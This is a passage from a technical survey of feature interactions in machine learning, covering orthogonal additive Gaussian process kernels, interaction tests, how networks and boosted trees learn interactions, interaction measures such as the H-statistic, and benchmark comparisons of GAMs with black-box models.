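Their remedy adapts a 2012 idea from Durrande and colleagues. Each one-feature function must average zero over the distribution of its feature, like the curves of a GAM. An interaction must average zero over each of its features, whatever the values of the others. The functional ANOVA imposes the same conditions when features are independent.

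To build them into the model, Lu and colleagues replace each base kernel with

k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − a(x)·a(x′)/A

where a(x) is the average of k(x, ·) over the feature's distribution and A is the average of a(x). This is the covariance of a random function once one knows that its average is exactly zero. Products of these constrained kernels then describe pure interactions, and the Newton-Girard recursion works as before. They call the result the orthogonal additive kernel.

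Suppose a feature has two equally common values, such as working day and day off, and the base kernel is 1 for two days of the same type and 0.5 for two days of different types. Then a(x) and A are both 0.75, so the constrained kernel is 0.25 for the same type and −0.25 for different types. The function's values on the two types are therefore perfectly negatively correlated, so if it adds 100 rentals on days off, it subtracts 100 on working days. For two such features, the product of constrained kernels allows only one pattern, which adds some amount when the features match and its negative when they don't. This is the same pattern as in the "exactly one" alarm, which has no main effects.

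Lu and colleagues also measured importance by the Sobol index of each fitted term, which has an exact formula for this kernel, instead of by the variance parameters. On the known function above, all nine starting points now led to the same solution, with the main effects in the right place. On pumadyn, the main effects of two features and the interaction between them explained over 99% of the variance of the fitted function. The model reached its best test error with only these three of the 255 possible terms.

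Pumadyn therefore contains an important interaction, as the additive model's large error in 2011 had suggested. The order attributed to that interaction has changed, which matters a great deal for understanding the model because two curves and a surface can be plotted on half a page, while a function of eight features can't be plotted at all.

The constraint makes the split of any given function unique, but it doesn't determine which function best describes the data. With the orthogonal additive kernel, main effects accounted for 97.1% of the variance in the concrete data, pairs for 2.6% and triples for 0.3%. Lu and colleagues also tried the product of the factors 1 + k̃i, which doesn't give each order its own variance. It predicted about as well, but the shares were 71% for main effects, 16% for pairs and 13% for triples. The estimated share of interactions therefore depends partly on how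 the kernel weights the orders in advance.

An interaction that accounts for a small share of the variance can still matter for accuracy. Suppose the best possible R² is 0.91 and interactions account for 3% of the function's variance. If the features are independent, leaving out the interactions raises the squared error from 0.09 to about 0.117 of the outcome's variance, an increase of 30%.

### Larger datasets

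The SUSY dataset contains five million particle collisions described by eight measurements, and the task is to predict which collisions produced supersymmetric particles. Lu and colleagues limited their model to main effects and pairwise interactions, which gives 36 possible terms. Five main effects and five pairs captured 96% of the variance and were enough to reach the model's best AUC, 0.865. The best neural network in their comparison reached 0.867, and a Gaussian process with an ordinary squared-exponential kernel reached 0.852.

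They also predicted which customers would leave a bank. Their model needed about five terms and had an AUC of 0.856, against 0.853 for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. One term, an interaction between age and whether the customer was active, raised the predicted risk for older inactive customers and younger active ones. Lu and colleagues conclude that older active customers are more likely to stay, but the interaction term alone doesn't establish this. It shows only the departure from the main effects, and the main effect of age raises the predicted risk for older customers, at least up to about 55. A reader has to add the main effect and the interaction to get the effect of age among active customers.

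Other researchers have since built on the same kernel. *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes* (2025) extends it to simulations whose output is a function, such as a curve over time. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses it to compute exact SHAP values.

### Testing whether features interact

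Limiting a model to pairwise interactions also makes it easier to test for interactions. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a function has only main effects and pairwise interactions, a Gaussian process of the same form can learn it at Stone's rate for two features. To test whether x1 matters, the paper multiplies all the kernels that involve x1 by a parameter δ and tests whether δ is zero.

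In one simulation, x1 affected the outcome only through its product with x2, and noise made up half of the outcome's variance. All tests were set to a false-positive rate of 10%. With 100 cases, the new test detected x1 in 95% of simulated datasets, compared with 20% for a GAM, whose test of x1 ignored interactions, and 53% for an older test based on an unrestricted Gaussian process. Detecting whether any pair of variables interacted was harder. The test found an interaction in 48% of datasets with 100 cases and 99% with 300.

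In the same simulation, however, a Gaussian process that allowed interactions of all orders but selected its features predicted better than the pairwise model, with a squared error of 0.24 against 0.35. Dropping irrelevant features is another way to reduce the number of dimensions. Wiecha and colleagues designed their model for testing and recommend using a GAM to plot the effects it finds.

In data on well water and obesity from 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina, the test found an interaction between arsenic and median income (p = 0.035). The fitted surface showed a stronger association between arsenic and obesity in richer tracts. But no tract had both high arsenic and high income relative to the rest, so the surface is an extrapolation for that combination.

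### Correlated features

Empty corners like this one arise when features depend on each other. Lu and colleagues list as a limitation that their kernel assumes independent features. Each constrained kernel uses the distribution of its own feature and does not account for how the features vary together.

The product x1·x2 of two standard normal features with correlation 0.5 shows the consequence. For any fixed x2, the product averages zero over the marginal distribution of x1, and the same holds with the features exchanged. The product therefore meets the kernel's constraint and counts entirely as interaction, with variance 1 if the features are treated as independent. Under Hooker's decomposition, the interaction's variance is only 0.45, which is the extra error that an additive model would have on this population.

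A kernel that follows Hooker's rule would have to use the joint distribution of the features. Ferrere and colleagues provide one component, an explicit set of basis functions for each term of Hooker's decomposition, leaving only the coefficients to estimate. Their construction still requires the condition in Hooker's theorem that rules out empty regions, so it wouldn't apply to the North Carolina data.

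### Computing cost

An exact Gaussian process has to store the kernel matrix K and solve a system of equations with it. For 10,000 cases, K has 100 million entries. With the usual method, doubling the number of cases multiplies the computing time by eight. Additive kernels also require summing many terms. Binois and Wycoff regard fitting so many terms as the main drawback of these models, and Lu and colleagues stopped at pairwise interactions on their larger problems to save computation.

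The usual solution is to summarise the data with a smaller number of artificial points, called inducing points. Lu and colleagues used 800 of them for SUSY. Low-order kernels need fewer inducing points than a full squared-exponential kernel, but the approximation doesn't always work well. On kin40k, a benchmark with 40,000 cases, the orthogonal additive kernel had a root-mean-squared error of 0.58, against 0.19 for a neural network. Missing high-order interactions probably don't explain the gap, because an approximate Gaussian process with the full squared-exponential kernel, which includes them, did even worse, at 0.68, while a support vector machine, another kernel method, reached 0.21. On two other benchmarks, protein and pol, the orthogonal additive kernel did worse than linear regression. Since it can represent nearly straight lines, the fitting must have gone wrong.

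Wagner, Nestler and Stoll (2024), in *Fast Evaluation of Additive Kernels*, sort the features into small groups, give each group its own kernel and speed up the calculations with an approximate Fourier method. An additive kernel of this kind can't represent an interaction between features that never share a group, so the accuracy depends on the grouping.

Højlund, Lykke-Møller and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist*, avoid approximating the kernel but require the data to lie on a special grid. Each grid point differs from a reference point in only a few features. With 500 features, six new values for each, and at most two features changed at once, the grid has 4,494,001 points, the size of their largest complete fit. They also modelled how a molecule's energy depends on its shape, using 24 features and 447,265 points, in hours. The method suits simulations, where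 researchers can choose the inputs, but not tables of patients or customers. If no point differs from the reference in more than two features, the data also contain no information about effects that appear only when three features change together.

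## How neural networks and boosted trees learn interactions

Before fitting a kernel model, the analyst largely decides how it will compare cases. Neural networks and boosted trees learn this during training. A network adjusts the weighted sums it computes from the features, and a tree-growing algorithm chooses which features to split on. Both can represent interactions of any order if they are large enough. Whether training finds a particular interaction depends on the amount of data and on which simpler effects accompany it.

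### How a hidden unit creates an interaction

A hidden unit adds up the features with weights, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the total. A network with one hidden layer predicts with a weighted sum of such units. Weighted sums are additive, so any interaction has to come from σ. For a unit σ(w1·x1 + w2·x2), the mixed second derivative is

w1·w2·σ″(w1·x1 + w2·x2)

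If both weights are nonzero and σ is not a straight line, this is not zero everywhere, so the features interact.

Two units that square their input give the product of two features exactly:

x1·x2 = ¼[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²]

For x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, ¼[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²] = ¼(25 − 1) = 6, which equals x1x2. Both squares contain x1² + x2², so subtracting them leaves only the product term, 4x1x2.

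Many networks use the function max(0, z) instead of a square. If x1 and x2 are conditions that equal 1 when they hold and 0 otherwise, a hidden unit that computes max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 only when both hold. An additive model can't predict the "exactly one" alarm at all when each condition holds half the time, but a network can compute it as x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), using that single hidden unit for the whole interaction.

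For a unit that applies σ to a weighted sum of k features, the mixed derivative with respect to all k features is the product of their weights and the kth derivative of σ. A squaring unit can therefore represent only pairwise interactions, because the third and higher derivatives of a square are zero, whereas a unit with a smooth S-shaped σ contains interactions of every order among its features.

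The weights of a network don't list its interactions, even in a very small network. The running example, f = x1 + (x2² − 1)/√2 + x1·x2, needs only two squaring units besides its straight-line part and a constant:

f ≈ x1 − 0.71 + 0.97·(0.46·x1 + 0.89·x2)² − 0.26·(0.89·x1 − 0.46·x2)²

Neither unit corresponds to the curve in x2 or to the interaction. Both contain a curve in x1 that f doesn't have, and the two curves cancel. Someone who inspected the units one at a time would misunderstand how the model uses x1.

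### Tree depth limits the order

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes/no questions about single features and predicts the value stored at the leaf the case reaches. Boosting fits small trees one after another, each to the errors that the earlier trees leave, and adds their predictions.

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, rewrite such a model as a sum over leaves. Each leaf contributes its value times a product of conditions, such as

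120 · [temperature ≥ 20 °C] · [day off]

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product involves only the features on the path to that leaf. In a tree of depth d, no path has more than d questions, so no leaf involves more than d features. Boosting adds leaves but never multiplies them, so the limit holds for the whole model, however many trees it has. With depth 1, every leaf depends on one feature and the model is a GAM. With depth 2, it is a pairwise GAM.

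A tree's depth sets only the maximum number of features that can interact. A path may split on the same feature twice, and a leaf that involves two features also contains main effects, as with the alarm that sounds only when two conditions both hold. Following a proposal by Lengerich and colleagues, Yang and colleagues therefore move the averages of each interaction term into the main effects before plotting. They stop at depth 3 because the tables for interactions of four or more features become too large to process easily.

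Analysts sometimes limit the number of leaves instead of the depth. A tree with d leaves has d − 1 splits, which can all lie on one path, so it can capture interactions among up to d − 1 features. *Boosting Algorithms* (Bühlmann and Hothorn, 2008) gives the limit as order d − 2 because it counts an interaction between two features as order one.

*Random Planted Forest* (2020) argues that boosting predicts well partly because shallow trees leave out high-order interactions, which usually take a lot of data to estimate. Shallow trees also have fewer leaves, so an analyst needs more trees. Yang and colleagues note that 100 trees have at most 400 leaves at depth 2 but 3,200 at depth 5.

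A 2008 *Comment* on Bühlmann and Hothorn's paper disputes the idea that single-split trees are best for classification when the truth is additive. In its simulation, an additive function described the boundary between the classes, yet single-split trees overfitted and misclassified more cases than larger trees did. But an additive boundary doesn't guarantee additive log-odds. If the probability of "yes" jumps from 10% to 90% where x1 + x2 passes 1, the boundary is additive, but the log-odds are a step function of the sum. That step function contains an interaction, so larger trees can represent it better.

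### Interactions that greedy splitting misses

A tree deep enough to represent an interaction may still fail to find it, because the usual algorithms choose one split at a time. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) analyse this problem in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, using d independent features that each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability. In this setting, the standard algorithm splits each group of cases on the feature that correlates most strongly with the outcome within that group.

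Suppose the outcome is x1·x2. Half the cases with x1 = 1 have the outcome 1 and half have −1, and the same is true of cases with x1 = −1. The correlation between x1 and the outcome is therefore zero, as it is for x2 and for every irrelevant feature. Once the tree has split on x1, x2 predicts the outcome perfectly, but the data provide no basis for splitting on x1 first, so the algorithm chooses more or less at random. With 1,000 features, a path of ten random splits includes x1 or x2 only about 2% of the time.

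Tan and colleagues prove that the number of cases greedy trees need to learn such a product grows exponentially with d, even if the data contain no noise. The same lower bound applies to random forests, which average many greedy trees. A search over all possible trees would need only a number of cases proportional to log d, but it takes too much computation for realistic problems.

### How simpler effects lead to interactions

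A greedy tree can learn x1 + x1·x2 without this problem. The main effect of x1 prompts the first split, and the interaction then shows up as an effect of x2 on either side of it. A function of ±1 features, written as a sum of products, has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature to those already present. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) found that this condition also governs one way of training neural networks.

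For example, x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 has the property. So does x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4, because the main effects already introduce all four features. The product x1·x2·x3 alone lacks the property, as does x1 + x1·x2 + x3·x4, whose last term introduces two new features at once.

The reason lies in how gradient descent changes the weights. In a hidden unit with weights w, the weight of feature k changes in proportion to the average of

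(y − prediction) · σ′(w·x) · xk

where w·x is the unit's weighted sum. Start with all these weights at zero and a prediction of zero. Then σ′ has the same value for every case, and the average is proportional to the correlation between y and xk. If y = x1·x2, that correlation is zero for every feature, and the weights don't move.

If y = x1 + x1·x2, the weight of x1 starts to grow, and σ′(w1·x1) then differs between x1 = 1 and x1 = −1. For the weight of x2, the interaction now contributes the average of x1·x2·σ′(w1·x1)·x2, which equals the average of x1·σ′(w1·x1) because x2² = 1. This average is no longer zero, so the weight of x2 starts to grow too.

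The table shows how the number of cases has to grow with the number of features d, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Outcome | Greedy tree | Two-layer network | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 | log d | d | at least d³ |
| x1·x2·x3 | exponential in d | more than d; d² is enough with one training method | at least d³ |

The kernel doesn't benefit from the lower-order terms because it doesn't change during training. The network's entries need more qualification. Abbe and colleagues proved their result for very wide two-layer networks that take tiny steps and use each case once, and some functions with specially balanced coefficients are exceptions. The d² comes from later work that Tan and colleagues cite, which used a different form of gradient descent. They also cite a proof that a two-layer network can learn x1·x2 from a number of cases roughly proportional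 to d. A pure interaction is therefore hard for networks, but much harder for greedy trees. If a 2023 conjecture about gradient descent is correct, networks need fewer cases than greedy trees whenever the property fails, and more whenever it holds.

Real features are seldom balanced, independent and two-valued, and an interaction usually comes with a main effect. But a weak main effect gives a greedy tree only a weak signal. For α·x1 + x2 + x1·x2·x3, Tan and colleagues show that the number of cases such a tree needs grows at least in proportion to 1/α², until it reaches the exponential limit. Halving the main effect of x1 therefore quadruples this minimum, even though the interaction stays the same size.

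### When networks need less data than kernels

The kernel's d³ is an example of a more general rule. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, study rotationally invariant kernels, which treat all directions in the space of features alike. They suppose that the outcome depends on only d0 of the d directions, and that the features vary r² times as much in those directions as in the others. The effective dimension is then

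D = max(d0, d/r²)

With between D^ℓ and D^(ℓ+1) training cases, kernel ridge regression learns essentially only the part of the function that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or less. Its remaining error is the variance of the higher-degree part.

A pairwise product has degree 2, so the kernel needs on the order of D² cases to learn it. Suppose there are 100 features and the outcome depends on ten directions. If all directions vary equally, D = 100 and the kernel needs roughly 10,000 cases. If the ten important directions have ten times the variance of the others, D = 10 and roughly 100 cases are enough. These figures are orders of magnitude, because the theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows.

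The limit applies to curves as well as interactions, since x2² also has degree 2. With 98 irrelevant features added to the running example and 1,000 cases, such a kernel would learn little more than the straight-line part. Its R² would be near 0.25, like a linear model's, while an additive model could come closer to 0.50.

A network can do better by giving small weights to the directions that don't matter. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the accuracy a network can reach with a given number of hidden units depends on d0 and not on D. Their proof shows that good weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. On training, they cite an example where the true function is a single hidden unit. A network can learn this function from about d·log d cases, whereas the kernel's error stays above a fixed level even if the number of cases grows as any fixed power of d.

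They also ran simulations with 1,024 features, of which 16 mattered. The outcome was a sum of products of two, three and four neighbouring features, so it consisted entirely of interactions. The kernel's error was much larger than the network's, and it learned interactions of each higher degree when it had roughly the predicted number of cases. The network's error also rose when the irrelevant features varied more, though less sharply than the kernel's. The theory doesn't account for this rise.

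Ghorbani and colleagues ran a test on real data using Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. On the original pictures, a two-layer network and the kernel methods were about equally accurate. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test pictures, which raises the effective dimension. The kernel methods' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell more slowly and stayed well above theirs. In a similar experiment with pictures of aeroplanes and cats, the gap between the network and a kernel derived from it grew from 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Kernels thus seem to do well on ordinary pictures because the parts that vary most also determine the class. The experiment doesn't separate interactions from nonlinear effects of single pixels, so it supports the account of effective dimension more directly than any claim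 about interactions.

A network lacks this advantage if it is extremely wide and its starting weights have a certain scale, because the weights inside σ then hardly move during training and the network behaves like a kernel method. Some kernel methods have part of this advantage. A Gaussian process that fits a separate length scale for each feature can learn to ignore irrelevant features, but not an irrelevant combination of features, such as a difference between two of them.

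### Which interactions trained networks contain

These results describe what networks can learn in principle. To find out what trained networks contain, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divided each input into nine or ten parts, such as patches of an image or phrases of a text. They then masked every possible combination of parts and recorded the output. The interaction of two parts is

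output with both − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither

If the score is 0 with neither part, 1 with either alone and 5 with both, the interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3. Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs", a fourth-order interaction in which all four words together push the output towards the meaning of heavy rain. A first-order effect involves a single part, so it isn't an interaction in the sense of the functional ANOVA. All these effects are changes from a masked input, not from an average over the data.

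An input with ten parts has 2,048 possible effects, because the method counts effects that require all parts of a set separately from effects that require at least one. Zhang, Ren and Lou examined image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Depending on the model, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 effects per input exceeded a small threshold. Using only the 100 largest effects, they reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997.

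The networks therefore seem to use far fewer interactions than they could, at least on a single input, but the method favours a short list. The researchers chose the ten parts, and in the image classifiers everything outside them stayed visible. The fitting procedure is also designed to find the split into "all" and "at least one" effects that makes the total as small as possible. Using 100 terms to describe about 1,000 outputs is only a moderate saving, and each input needs a new list, although the lists overlap. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, 100 common effects covered an average of 83.0% of the sizeable effects in each photograph.

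Zhang, Ren and Lou then tested whether the effects generalise. They trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and counted an effect as generalisable if both copies had it. Measured by total size, over 70% of the first-order effects generalised, but only about 33% of the sixth-order effects did. High-order interactions in a trained network are thus more likely than low-order effects to reflect chance patterns in its training data.

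### Two phases of training

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked the same kind of effects during training, in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. Before training, interactions of middle order dominated. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order interactions shrank while low-order ones grew. In the second phase, interactions of gradually higher order appeared. Soon after the second phase began, the gap between training and test error started to widen, although test accuracy was still improving.

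The pattern at the start of training can arise without any learning, because random outputs also appear to contain many middle-order interactions. An effect of order k, which involves k parts of the input, is a signed sum of 2^k outputs. If the outputs were independent noise, its typical size would grow like 2^(k/2). An input with ten parts has 10 sets of one part, 210 sets of six and one set of ten. Multiplying the number of sets by the typical effect size gives totals in the ratio 14 to 1,680 to 32 for orders one, six and ten.

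*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this growth in noise to explain the second phase. It treats training as a regression on the interactions of the finished network, with noise whose variance doubles with each additional order. A regression shrinks noisy terms most, so heavy noise suppresses high-order interactions, which return as the noise falls during training. The predicted distributions closely match the measured ones, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because Ren and colleagues took the true interactions from the finished network and chose the best-fitting noise level at each stage. The theory explains the sequence in which interactions appear but doesn't predict when they will appear.

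Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* that during overfitting, high-order interactions that largely cancel each other emerge on only some training cases. Two networks of similar accuracy usually had completely different sets of such cases if the parameters in their early layers differed. If these interactions reflected the process behind the data, we would expect them to appear on the same cases in both networks.

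### Do middle orders stay weak?

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the two-phase account. It reports that networks represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly but middle-order ones weakly, and that this U-shaped pattern appears by about the tenth pass through the data and lasts until the end of training. The pattern was found in networks for images, text and 3D shapes, and in two networks for tabular data.

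They use a different definition of order, however. In the two-phase papers, it is the number of parts that act together. Deng and colleagues always measure the interaction of two parts, and the order m is the number of other parts that are visible at the time. They average the interaction over all contexts of size m and only then take its absolute value. With ten parts, m runs from 0 to 8, and the two definitions treat the same effect very differently:

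| Effect that requires | Order in the two-phase papers | Where it appears in the bottleneck measure |
|---|---|---|
| two parts | 2 | equally at every m from 0 to 8 |
| three parts | 3 | from m = 1, growing in proportion to m |
| all ten parts | 10 | only at m = 8 |

An effect of this kind is never strongest at a middle value of m, no matter how many parts it requires. A model can therefore have weak middle-order interactions, as Deng and colleagues define them, and still have many interactions among, say, five parts.

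With random outputs, the two-phase measure peaks in the middle, while the bottleneck measure dips there. The dip occurs because there are 70 contexts of size 4 but only one each of sizes 0 and 8, and averaging over 70 independent values shrinks the result by a factor of about eight. The two findings don't conflict, but averaging alone could produce part of the U shape.

In a related explanation, Deng and colleagues argue that the training signals from many different contexts tend to cancel, so the network learns little. Their proof assumes that these signals average to zero. To match the observed curves, they also replace the number of input parts with a much smaller effective number.

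They also trained networks to favour interactions of particular orders. Networks that relied on interactions in small contexts generalised better and were harder to fool with small changes to the input, while those that relied on large contexts fitted the training data better.

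## How much accuracy interactions add on real data

The interactions in a trained model don't necessarily improve its predictions. Some reflect chance patterns in the training data, and others only reproduce curves that an additive model could have fitted directly. To measure how much accuracy interactions add on a real dataset, an analyst has to compare models that can use them with models that can't, on data held out from training.

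### Splitting the gain

Suppose boosted trees reach an R² of 0.75 on a dataset where linear regression reaches 0.25. Fitting an additive and a pairwise model as well splits the difference into three parts:

- gain from curves = R²(additive) − R²(linear)
- gain from pairs = R²(pairwise) − R²(additive)
- gain from higher orders = R²(unrestricted) − R²(pairwise)

In the running example with noise of variance 1, the best linear model scores 0.25. Allowing curves raises the best score to 0.50, and adding pairwise interactions raises it to 0.75. Higher-order interactions add nothing. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends a similar sequence of models, starting with linear models or decision trees and using a GAM as a step towards more complex models.

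The share of the accuracy gain that comes from interactions varies widely between datasets. In experiments by Duvenaud and colleagues (2011), nonlinear effects of individual variables accounted for 81% of the total improvement over linear regression on the concrete data, but only 13% on the simulated robot arm data.

The accuracy gained from interactions is easiest to isolate when the models differ only in the interactions they allow. With boosted trees, an analyst can set the depth to 1, then to 2, and then leave it unrestricted, while keeping the same program, data splits and tuning budget. If the additive model uses splines and the unrestricted model is a neural network, the difference in accuracy also depends on how well each handles jumps, categories and missing values.

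Allowing for interactions can reduce accuracy. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* notes that, for a fixed number of rules, an ensemble with many high-order rules has fewer of the simple rules that best capture main effects. Larger trees can therefore make predictions worse if the outcome depends mostly on main effects.

### Measuring the interactions in one model

A nested comparison doesn't show which features interact. For this, Friedman and Popescu proposed the H-statistic, which uses partial dependence. Write Fj and Fk for the partial dependence of a model on two single features and Fjk for its partial dependence on both together, each shifted to average zero. Then

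H²jk = Σ [Fjk(xij, xik) − Fj(xij) − Fk(xik)]² / Σ Fjk(xij, xik)²

where the sums run over the cases i. H²jk is 0 if the joint effect of the two features is the sum of their separate effects. If the features are independent, it is 1 when their joint effect is pure interaction. In the running example it is 1/3. Some programs give the square root instead, here 0.58, which makes the same interaction look stronger.

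To test whether feature j interacts with anything at all, the analyst compares the whole model F, also shifted to average zero, with the sum of Fj and the partial dependence on all the other features together:

H²j = Σ [F(xi) − Fj(xij) − Fothers(xi)]² / Σ F(xi)²

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) contains a function that is useful for trying this out, x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4. If the features are independent standard normals, the four terms have variances 1, 1, 1 and 4, which gives

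| Feature | Terms that involve it jointly with others | H²j |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | none | 0 |
| x2 | x2·x3 and 2·x2·x3·x4 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| x3 | x2·x3 and 2·x2·x3·x4 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| x4 | 2·x2·x3·x4 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The pair statistics miss the largest term. H² for x3 and x4 is zero because averaging over x2 removes the three-way product. For x2 and x4, H² is 0/0 because their joint partial dependence is flat. In a fitted model, that denominator would be just a small amount of noise, and H² could be large for a pair that barely affects predictions. An analyst should therefore look at the single-feature values first, and check the size of the joint effect before trusting a high pair value.

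The same paper splits a model of hourly bike rentals into main effects and interactions. Hour and temperature have both, but working day has only two-way interactions. A plot of working day alone would be flat, presumably because working days and days off have similar average rentals, spread differently over the day.

Even if the process is additive, a flexible model fitted to noisy data will have an H² above zero. Friedman and Popescu therefore fit a model with main effects only, generate artificial outcomes from it, refit the flexible model to those outcomes and compute H² again. Repeating this many times shows which H² values arise without any interaction. The check matters most when features are correlated, because a rule with several features may then reflect only their main effects, as *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) warns.

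Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl proposed a single number for the whole model, its interaction strength:

IAS = E[(f − fmain)²] / E[(f − f0)²]

where f0 is the mean prediction and fmain is f0 plus all the main effects. They estimate the main effects with accumulated local effects, which add up small changes in prediction among cases with similar values of a feature and so mostly avoid combinations that never occur. For independent features, the interaction strength is one minus the additive share. It is 1/3 for the running example and 5/7 for the function with four features.

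They also used interaction strength to choose a model. According to *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022), they searched over support vector machines, boosted trees and random forests for models with low error, few features, simple main effects and low interaction strength. Such a search produces a range of models, so an analyst can see how much the error rises as interaction strength falls. The interaction strength of one model can't show this, because an overfitted model can have strong interactions and still predict worse than a GAM.

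### Using a black box to improve a theory

When a black box predicts better than a scientific theory, the cases where they disagree can show what the theory lacks. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, made this into a procedure:

1. Train a flexible model on a very large dataset.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data.
3. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
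4. Work out what those cases have in common, add a term for it to the simple model, and repeat.

When researchers compare a theory's predictions with raw data, as they have traditionally done, many of the largest errors are noise. If ten people judge a dilemma on which the population is evenly split, the observed share choosing either option has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A network trained on a huge number of similar judgements may estimate the true share better than those ten people's answers do.

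Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to part of the Moral Machine dataset, which has about 40 million decisions on whom a driverless car should spare. One pattern they found was an "age of responsibility", where crossing the road illegally counted less against children than against adults. This is an interaction between age and legality, so a theory that gives each a fixed weight can't represent it. They checked the new effects on independent data, which is necessary because a network also learns the quirks of its training data.

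Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) have since used the procedure in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Their black box was a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. A better black box can expose more of a theory's errors, so a small advantage for one network doesn't prove that the theory is nearly complete.

### Comparisons that mislead

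Tuning one model more than another is the easiest way to get a comparison wrong, and it can favour either side. The effect is easy to see in TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that *TabArena* (2025) introduced with a public leaderboard open to new methods. *Position* (2026) counts 30 datasets with yes/no outcomes, eight with several classes and 13 with numerical outcomes.

TabArena rates methods with the Elo system from chess. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula that connects two ratings with the probability that method m beats method j:

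P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Rm)/400))

A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by convention. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the full leaderboard of 99 entries at the end of October 2026. It includes the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is a pairwise GAM built from small trees, and LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Settings | EBM | LightGBM | Probability that LightGBM wins |
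|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1,192 | 1,184 | 49% |
| Tuned | 1,220 | 1,368 | 70% |
| Tuned, several versions averaged | 1,254 | 1,411 | 71% |

With tuning, the boosted trees beat the program that stops at pairwise interactions on about seven datasets in ten. A comparison of the two at default settings would suggest that stopping at pairs loses no accuracy. Position also notes that averaging several tuned versions of a model is essential for seeing what it can do.

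Even a comparison of tuned models can mislead if the tuning leaves out an important setting. In an earlier study, Kraus and colleagues found that IGANN, a GAM made of neural networks, could outperform EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They attribute the difference to the earlier study having set EBM's number of interactions to zero.

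When features are correlated, single-feature curves can absorb part of an interaction. The measured gain from adding interactions may then understate their role in the process that generated the data, though it is still the right figure for predictions in the same population. Correlation can also make the H² and interaction strength of a tree ensemble too large.

The size of interactions also depends on the scale of the outcome. If y = exp(x1 + x2), where x1 and x2 are independent standard normals, main effects account for 2/(e + 1) ≈ 54% of the variance of y and interactions account for the other 46%. But log y is x1 + x2, which has no interactions. An analyst who predicts prices or incomes may therefore find large interactions that disappear after taking logarithms. Fitting the additive model on both scales before looking for interactions takes little time and can remove the need for them.

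### GAMs against common black boxes

*General Pitfalls* cites work by Hand, from more than 15 years earlier, which found that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones on datasets from the public UCI repository. The finding is about simple models in general, so it doesn't show how much accuracy comes from interactions and how much from nonlinear effects.

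Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*, compared the traditional spline-based GAM and four newer kinds with six standard models on twelve datasets, ranging from 205 used cars to 103,904 airline passengers. One weakness was that they left most models at default or developer-recommended settings. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, fixed this by searching extensively over settings, totalling 68,500 model runs, when they compared seven GAMs with seven common machine-learning models on twenty datasets. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

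A few datasets on which a GAM is as accurate as the black boxes are enough to refute a strict trade-off, in which every gain in interpretability reduces accuracy. GAMs could still be moderately less accurate on average. In this literature, "GAM" also includes models with interactions. In the 2022 study, EBM had ten pairwise interactions, and GAMI-Net also fitted pairs. ExNN passed weighted sums of all the features through curves, which creates interactions in the same way as a hidden unit in a neural network. When such a model matches a black box, this is evidence that simple interactions are enough, but it doesn't show that a model needs no interactions.

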